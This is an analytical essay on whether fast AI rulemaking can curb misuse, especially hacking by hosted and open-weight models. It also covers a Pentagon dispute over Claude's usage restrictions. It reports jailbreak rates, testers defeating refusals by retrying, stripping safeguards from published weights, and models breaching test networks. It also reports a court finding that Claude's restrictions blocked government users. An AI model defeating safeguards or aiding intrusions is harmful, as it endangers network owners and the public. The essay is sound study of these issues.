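Regulators can reasonably reply that every new law starts with few staff, because no government hires hundreds of inspectors for a rule that does not exist yet. Staff numbers have since grown. The AI Office, created in 2024, now has more than 140 people. The enforcement unit at BIS grew from 247 positions in 2024 to 299 in 2026, and the UK institute reached about 250 people within two years of its launch. The EU also planned for this growth by giving the AI Office a year to talk to developers before its powers began.

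The reply is strongest for the AI Office, which sent its first formal requests 22 days after it gained the power to do so. But its workload has grown along with its staff. Officials set the target of 140 people before the Digital Omnibus gave the Office more systems to supervise, and before models could break into well-defended computer networks. Staff who join in 2027 will arrive after the first major cases have begun.

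BIS has grown more in response to other events than to the chip rules. About 60 per cent of the increase in its funding between 2013 and 2024 came in 2022 and 2023, and it used that money mainly to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to create the office for supply chains. From 2022, Congress could have funded more inspectors to match the chip rules.

The British example also suggests that a government can build technical capacity before it makes a rule. Britain hired its testers without an AI law for them to enforce, and they have learned how the strongest models behave by testing them. A government that hired testers first would know much more when it wrote its rules, which would ease the difficulty that Collingridge described. Its legislature would still need to give the testers the power to insist on access.

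## Does fast rulemaking carry over to misuse of obedient AI?

Inspectors and testers mostly deal with companies. The people who misuse AI may be a company's customers, strangers with a downloaded copy, or officials of the government that employs the inspectors. An argument that fast rulemaking will protect the public has to cover all of them. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. Governments have made some AI rules fast.
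2. The powers they used also reach the people who misuse AI.
3. A rule arrives before the harm spreads.
4. Officials can check whether people comply.
5. The rule lasts as long as the danger does.
6. The government is not itself the misuser.

If all six hold, governments can handle misuse, and developers can concentrate on making systems that do what people ask.

A rule can "handle" misuse such as fraud or fake nudes without preventing every case, if it makes the harm much rarer. Police do not stop all telephone fraud, but few people conclude that the law cannot control telephones. Even one successful attack on a power grid may be too many, so premises that support a conclusion about fraud may not support the same conclusion about sabotage.

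Governments have made some AI rules quickly. A few examples are enough to show this, even if they are the famous ones, but they don't show that the next rule will be fast. Fast rules came where officials already had the power to act or where nobody defended the conduct. Hacking has few defenders and is already a crime in most countries. A rule for developers whose models help hackers is different, because the same models help programmers and security staff, who defend them.

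### Whom the powers reach

Governments have acted fastest against firms. How much that helps depends on whether a firm stands between the misuser and the model.

| Misuser | Levers before the harm | Levers after the harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | The developer refuses, monitors and screens, and a government can order it to withdraw the model | Account bans, the developer's records, prosecution | Tricks that get past the safeguards, borrowed accounts |
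| Person running an open-weight model | Pressure on the developer before release, limits on hardware, better defences | Prosecution, if police find the person | Nobody can watch or withdraw the copy |
| State or large company | A supplier's contract terms, regulators, export controls on rival states | Courts, fines, elections, sanctions | It can build its own model, and a state can change the rules |

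A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. This lets the developer detect misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban users and withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can also give different people different versions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after tests found critical hacking abilities, and days later gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an older model.

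These safeguards sometimes fail. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI found that Astra declined 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Closing an account after three blocked attempts would cut that chance to about 23 per cent per account. Because an attacker could then open another account, checks on who opens accounts matter as much as the model's refusals. Governments know how to require such checks because banks already make them.

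A person who runs an open-weight model has no provider to make those checks. AISI points out that developers lose these options permanently once they publish the weights. Someone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, though this is sometimes unnecessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

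The best documented case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Vetted security partners tested it during those weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the company then released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but their result agrees with AISI's experience of other open-weight models.

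Most people cannot yet run a model of this size at home and would have to rent a server. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which fill 320 gigabytes at one byte each, about ten times the memory of the best graphics cards for home computers. A government could require the firms that rent out servers to check their customers, much as BIS now wants buyers of H200 chips to do. This would help only temporarily, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less.

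Banning open-weight models would be a more drastic measure. Lawfare reports a claim by a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for such a ban every three to five months. These companies compete with open-weight models. A US ban would bind American businesses that use Chinese models, but not the Chinese developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems.

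A large company is easier to find and punish than either of these individuals because it has an address and assets it could lose. X changed Grok within days when several governments objected. But a large company can also resist a regulator by lobbying for a softer rule or paying for a long court case. Ordinary law can't reach a rival state, and chip controls, the main attempt to limit what such a state can do with AI, have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models.

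The second premise is therefore mostly true for customers of hosted models and for companies, but false for people with their own copies of a model unless the government acts on the developer before release.

### Whether a rule arrives before the ability spreads

A rule meant to prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model has to take effect before the release, because nobody can recall the copies. Regulators can estimate how long they have from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a well-guarded closed model becomes the first that can break into an ordinary company's network without human help. If, some months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same, the rule has to take effect within those months.

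*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) puts open-weight models six to seven months, or 183 to 213 days, behind closed ones in hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, matched the scores the best closed models had reached that much earlier. The table compares this window with a shorter and a longer one. A case passes a window if its duties applied within that time of its trigger.

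| Case | Binding text | Duties apply | First enforcement | 3 months | 6–7 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on two Claude models | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US ruling on cloned voices | 18 days | 18 days | No clear case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US chip rule of 2022 | 42 days | 42 to 56 days | Guilty pleas by 39 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korean deepfake law | 50 days | 50 days | Arrests already under way under an older offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
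| China's Interim Measures | 222 days | 258 days | First approvals by day 278 | No | No | Yes |
| EU ban on nudifiers | 7 months | 11 months | None in the first days | No | No | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | 19 months | 31 months | 31 months | No | No | No |
| EU chapter on general-purpose models | 20 months | 32 months | 45 months | No | No | No |

Biden's order took 11 months and the California and New York laws took about three years, so none of them produced even a binding text within any of the three windows. If governments had six to seven months, four rules would have applied in time. China's Measures would have missed by at least 45 days. The EU's ban on nudifiers entered into force six days before a seven-month window closed, but companies did not yet have to obey it. Enforcement was much rarer. Only the order against Anthropic clearly reached a named firm under the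 new rule itself before the window closed.

The right width for the window is uncertain. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January 2026. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on 3 December. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by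 accident, so the secret tests are probably the fairer comparison.

The same four rules fit within a three-month window as within a seven-month one. But for three of them, the count starts only when the problem was already obvious, and officials first have to notice a new ability and agree that it is dangerous. If that takes six weeks, a seven-month window leaves 171 days, and all four rules still fit. A three-month window leaves 49 days, so the chip rule would fit with a week to spare and the South Korean law would miss by a day. Even the order against Anthropic took about two months if the count starts at Mythos Preview.

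A real case followed the same sequence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months later. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article in Spanish, that in one test of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built a working attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. The US government acted in those months, but none of its actions, including the June executive order and the testing framework, placed any duty on Z.ai.

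The four rules in force by then came in time, but none of them covered the publication of model weights. A rule that did would face opposition from developers, researchers and companies that rely on free models, so its prospects are closer to those of California's vetoed SB 1047 than to those of South Korea's deepfake law. It would also have to bind Chinese developers. Chinese ministries could issue such a rule without a vote, but if they took as long as they did over the Interim Measures, the next model of this kind would be released before the rule.

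Optimists can reasonably reply that the window is useful even without any rule. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners used restricted access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that policy should no longer centre on denying attackers access to the best models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reaches the same conclusion from a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

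Even after a flaw is found and repaired, users have to install the repair. Until they do, attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases, for about US$1,000 each, from repairs that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Browser makers can shorten the delay between publishing and delivering a repair faster than a legislature could order them to. Hospitals and water companies, which often run old software, cannot move as quickly.

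### How fast the target moves

AISI's 2026 tests show how much AI models' hacking ability can change while a government prepares a rule. In April, Mythos Preview completed a small, weakly defended practice network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. About eight months later, on 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports on its hardest network so far. That network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never did.

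AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Even so, a rule written in April to cover models that could beat the easier network would have described an ability that was no longer remarkable by December.

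OpenAI knew about Astra's hacking skill by early August. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model with similar skill would appear in about February or March 2027. With a three-month lag, the date would have been November 2026. AISI cautioned in July that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match the sharpest recent jumps. Moonshot chose to remove hacking material from a model's training, which shows that a developer can choose not to match those jumps. The lag is an average of many companies' choices and could grow if more of them did the same.

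An ability can also spread without a matching spread of harm. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in *Interconnects* in April that the alarm after Mythos was misguided. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, but it is limited because the period was short and attackers rarely reveal which tools they used. Low-effort attacks on small targets may also never become public.

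Overall, the premise about timing holds when a government already has power over the firm that owns the model. No rule in the table would have helped with open-weight models, and the months before their release are most useful to people who repair software.

### Checking compliance, and keeping the rule

Regulators do not need to inspect every firm, because a few audits can be enough to make the others comply. This works for hosted models because the developer's logs record what customers typed, and a court can order the company to hand them over. No such records exist for a private copy, and the threat of inspection deters people only if there is some chance they will be inspected.

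Checks on developers before release face a different problem, because a single developer releasing a dangerous model is enough to defeat them. Ninety per cent compliance would be excellent for a rule on food labels. But suppose the seven Chinese developers that *Red Lines* counted all had to withhold dangerous models, and each had a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all seven would comply is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent.

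For the same reason, reversing a rule does more harm. When the Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement after 18 days, it could still have imposed another. But a government that relaxed a ban on publishing model weights for a month could not recall the weights developers had published in the meantime.

However, hacking tools lose value as defenders repair the weaknesses they exploit, so a rule on them might need to last only a year or two. Most governments can easily keep a popular rule for that long. The argument does not extend to biological weapons, because people cannot be vaccinated against a new pathogen within days. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other AI abilities from its hacking tests.

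### When the government is the misuser

The argument so far has assumed that the government wants to prevent misuse. But officials can also want a powerful system for purposes that many citizens would call misuse, such as watching political opponents, and an obedient system would be more useful to them. A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 shows what can happen when a developer tries to limit how a government customer uses its system.

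In July 2025, Anthropic signed a US$200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). The designation stops the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

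The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company.

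On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The opinion, in D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applies a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, sets out the majority's reasons:

- Restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.
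- The two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation that was under way.
- The Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that it considered essential, and not because the company supported more regulation of AI.
- Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

The government has a serious case. Soldiers could die if a model refused a task in the middle of an operation, and Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, called this "deeply sobering". Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If a company could veto lawful military uses of a product that the armed forces depend on, it would have a power over defence that no legislature had given it. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from another company, and the label also restricted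 what contractors could use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. In her view, the risks it covers do not include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A buyer can plan around a supplier that states in advance what its product will not do, unlike a supplier that secretly sabotages its product. Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic, among them retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, while one person filed for the government. The number of briefs shows how widely the case worried people, but has no bearing on which reading of the law is right.

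The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Both rulings were still in effect in mid-November, so one designation was unlawful and the other, for the same conduct, was in force.

Neither lawsuit depended on proof that the Pentagon had used Claude, or planned to use it, to watch Americans or to kill without human control. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that the government misused AI, but good evidence about who could stop it from doing so.

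The label hurt Anthropic at once, while the courts took about five and six months to rule on it. The June order against Fable and Mythos ended before any court had ruled. Judges are an essential check on officials, but they are as slow as the slow cases in the table, so an official's action can take effect long before a court rules on it, whether the action is wise or wrong.

The Pentagon also complained, in part, that Claude did not do what its users asked. A fully obedient model would have satisfied that complaint. A model's refusals and its developer's contract terms are among the few checks on a government before it acts. Obedient AI removes the refusals by design, and blacklisting a developer weakens the contract terms, because other developers can see what happens to a company that refuses.

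A promise to stay within "all lawful purposes" restrains a government only as much as the law does. Legislators wrote most of the rules on surveillance when people had to read the messages and watch the cameras, which limited how many citizens a government could follow. An AI system that can do both at scale may allow kinds of surveillance that nobody thought to forbid. The pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology, also affects the laws that bind governments, and officials have less reason to update those quickly.

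Within four months, the same administration penalised the same company first because its model was too restricted and then because its safeguards were too weak. The two actions are more consistent than they sound, because in both, officials claimed the right to decide who may use a powerful model and for what, allowing the US military and excluding foreigners. That right can serve public safety, but it gives no protection when the officials who hold it are the danger, and a change of government can quickly transfer it to different officials.

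China's rules raise the same concern more clearly. Its ministries regulated chatbots quickly, largely to keep political speech within limits that suit the government.

Democracies still have defences against a government that misuses AI, as Judge Lin's ruling shows. Congress could also forbid particular uses, and a developer could refuse and accept the loss, as Anthropic did. But a developer's refusal has limited effect by itself, because a ministry can turn to a competitor or run an open-weight model, which comes with no contract and no supplier who might object.

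### What technical researchers can count on

Researchers who work on making AI follow instructions often leave misuse to governments, and there is a sensible case for doing so. No field solves every problem, and nearly every rule in this area depends on obedient models, because a company cannot comply with an order to block hacking requests if its model doesn't follow the company's instructions. Most of the strongest models still run on their developers' servers, where governments have acted within days. Defenders have so far had some months before comparable open-weight models appeared, and the feared wave of attacks was not yet visible by early October. On this reading, a researcher who makes a hosted model more reliable gives regulators something they can use and has good reason to expect that they will use it.

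The argument against this division of labour is that it leaves governments with the parts of the problem they are worst placed to solve. A model that follows instructions perfectly will follow those of the person who downloads it. The lag before that happens is about three to ten months, depending on the estimate, and rules that face organised opposition have taken longer. A better method for making models obedient can also spread to open-weight developers, who may use it without the safeguards. The Pentagon dispute also suggests that government, the institution researchers are counting on, may itself object when a model refuses.

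Which of these readings fits depends largely on what the researcher is building. Someone who improves monitoring for a hosted service can reasonably rely on existing powers, but someone who plans to publish weights cannot, because nobody has powers to use after publication. AISI names training methods, safeguards, audits and staged access as areas where technical work could reduce the risks of open-weight models, though it adds that no current approach guarantees safety. A safeguard that survived modification would still operate on a private computer when regulation came late, though such work does not replace a regulator.
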